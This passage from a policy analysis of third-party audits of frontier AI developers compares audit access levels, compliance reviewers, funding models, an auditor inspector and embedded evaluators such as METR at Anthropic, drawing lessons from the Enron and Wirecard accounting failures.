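An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so at Wirecard she would have accepted the trustee's letters. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself, which would have led her to the Singapore bank. But she assumes that the company isn't deceiving her, so she might have accepted a forged reply. She could also have missed PowerSchool's portal if she did not sample it. At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default.

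More access would not have solved the problem of Enron's Raptors, because Andersen already had the facts. Two other features of AAL-3 might have helped: someone other than the auditee pays the auditor, and an oversight body reads the full report and can inspect the audit.

METR's work at Anthropic resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it mainly addressed how much AI was speeding up research, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an AAL-2 audit of the whole company. The levels would be more useful if auditors stated one for each claim.

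Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard to show how relying on a few large clients and feeling pressure to keep them can distort an auditor's judgement. They add that Andersen's consulting for Enron led it to audit its own work. This account fits Enron well but explains less about Wirecard, where the best-documented failure was EY's reliance on weak evidence and the inquiries did not establish that EY feared losing the client.

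Their lesson about fraud fits Wirecard better. They argue that because audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, an audit regime should either state which kinds of deception it does not cover or pay for unusually deep access and testing. Auditors may well prefer the disclaimer because it costs nothing, but financial auditors' disclaimer about forged documents did not protect Wirecard's investors.

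### Compliance reviews and who should do them

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is narrower than auditing the whole company. The reviewer would not assess whether the framework is adequate. Of the six kinds of reviewer they compare, the Big Four accounting firms and specialist AI evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, have the most complementary strengths.

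| Criterion | Big Four firms | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Low | High |
| Risk management | High | Medium |
| Experience of compliance reviews | High | Low |
| Public reputation | High | High |
| Handling of sensitive information | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the earlier cases are a reason to rate the accountants lower. EY is a Big Four firm and Andersen had similar standing, but long experience did not make either firm insist on good evidence or refuse bad accounting. The evaluators have also gained experience reviewing companies since 2025.

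Homewood and colleagues suggest combining accountants and AI specialists. This makes sense because an accountant knows how to demand complete records, and an AI specialist is more likely to notice that a test is too easy. At PowerSchool, someone with technical expertise would probably have asked how support staff logged in. But each reviewer may assume the other has checked something, much as LastPass and its sister company were unsure who should investigate an alert. One lead reviewer should therefore sign the whole report and take responsibility for it.

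A compliance review would do little about a weak framework, because a developer with low standards could pass it every year. LastPass's staff, for example, could have obeyed every rule about company laptops and still opened their work vaults on their home computers.

### Who should pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", according to Formosa Deportiva. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including payment by insurers, by a fund run by a regulator, by business customers in regulated industries, or through a levy on all developers. They do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

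The Gujarat experiment supports a central fund, at least when combined with random assignment and back-checks. A levy of $10 million, a small sum for this industry, would pay for ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. That incentive works for ordinary losses, but an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. An insurer with a $1 billion limit has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance suits the everyday use of AI better than the most uncertain risks of developing it. A levy is therefore a better way to fund audits of catastrophic risk.

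If someone other than the audited company had paid the auditors, Andersen's Houston partners might have found it easier to reject Enron's Raptor transactions. EY would also have had one less motive to go easy on Wirecard, but it would still have needed to confirm the company's cash balances with the bank.

### An inspector of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and, if necessary, withdraw their credentials. This body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

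This repair works well in cases where auditors failed to gather evidence. An inspector who opened EY's Wirecard file would have seen that EY relied on the trustee for evidence of the cash. An inspector who collected the reports of Delve's customers could have noticed the identical text. Deloitte's review of Andersen skipped the Enron audit, but there are so few frontier AI developers that an inspector could examine every audit of them.

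An inspector would help less with difficult judgments, where she might share the auditor's view. She would also need the same scarce expertise as the evaluators, and some inspectors would probably come from the firms they inspect. Political control is another risk, as the replacement of most of the PCAOB's board showed. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint the board and that many of its members come from outside the AI and auditing industries. That would help, though rival governments may find it hard to agree.

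### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months with almost the same access as an employee. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States already does this at its most important banks and at nuclear power plants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR and set out criteria for evaluators, including that they should not hold shares in the company.

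According to NDTV, six METR employees have company computers and office space at Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR has the deepest access and similar rights to publish. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

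Embedding evaluators in the company would probably have worked well at PowerSchool, where anyone who spent a week with the support staff would have seen the portal. It would have helped less at Wirecard, because the crucial evidence was at a bank in Singapore, not in the company's offices. At Enron, working more closely with the client's staff could have worsened the auditors' bias. Developers could reduce this risk by replacing embedded evaluators every year or two and by using more than one organisation, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends.

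The bigger weakness so far is the public's limited access to the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions on research speed. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said that the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, so later reports may contain more.

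McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the evidence. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. A second evaluator with the same access could recheck the main calculations and publish only whether it agreed. This would protect the confidential details and provide better evidence than METR's word alone.

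### False comfort

Some critics fear that such reviews will reassure people without making AI much safer. Formosa Deportiva describes critics who compare involving the companies in writing the rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. thezvi reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms for OpenAI's assessors unacceptable. Even Apollo Research, one of those assessors, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give the findings little weight.

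Homewood and colleagues accept that a mistaken finding of compliance could create a false sense of security, but argue that developers can reduce the risk by giving reviewers enough information, hiring more than one reviewer, and avoiding firms that sell them other services. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level and untested assumptions, and that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would make things worse.

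These are good answers, but most of them depend on the developer choosing a demanding review, and some companies will prefer an easy one. In the least ambitious version that Homewood and colleagues outline, an accounting firm would read the company's policies and organisation charts without turning the framework into specific checks. The company would then announce only that a review had taken place, and would not delay anything because of it. Such an announcement should hardly change anyone's opinion of the developer's safety.

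Whether a weak audit is worse than none depends on how other people respond. Suppose that customers, journalists and officials would together find 60% of serious problems without an audit, and that an audit independently finds a third. If the others keep checking as before, the total found rises to 73%. If a clean report makes them relax and they find only 30%, the total falls to 53%. The audit does harm whenever the share found by the others drops below 40%. An auditor who describes the gaps in her work on the first page gives them a reason to keep checking.
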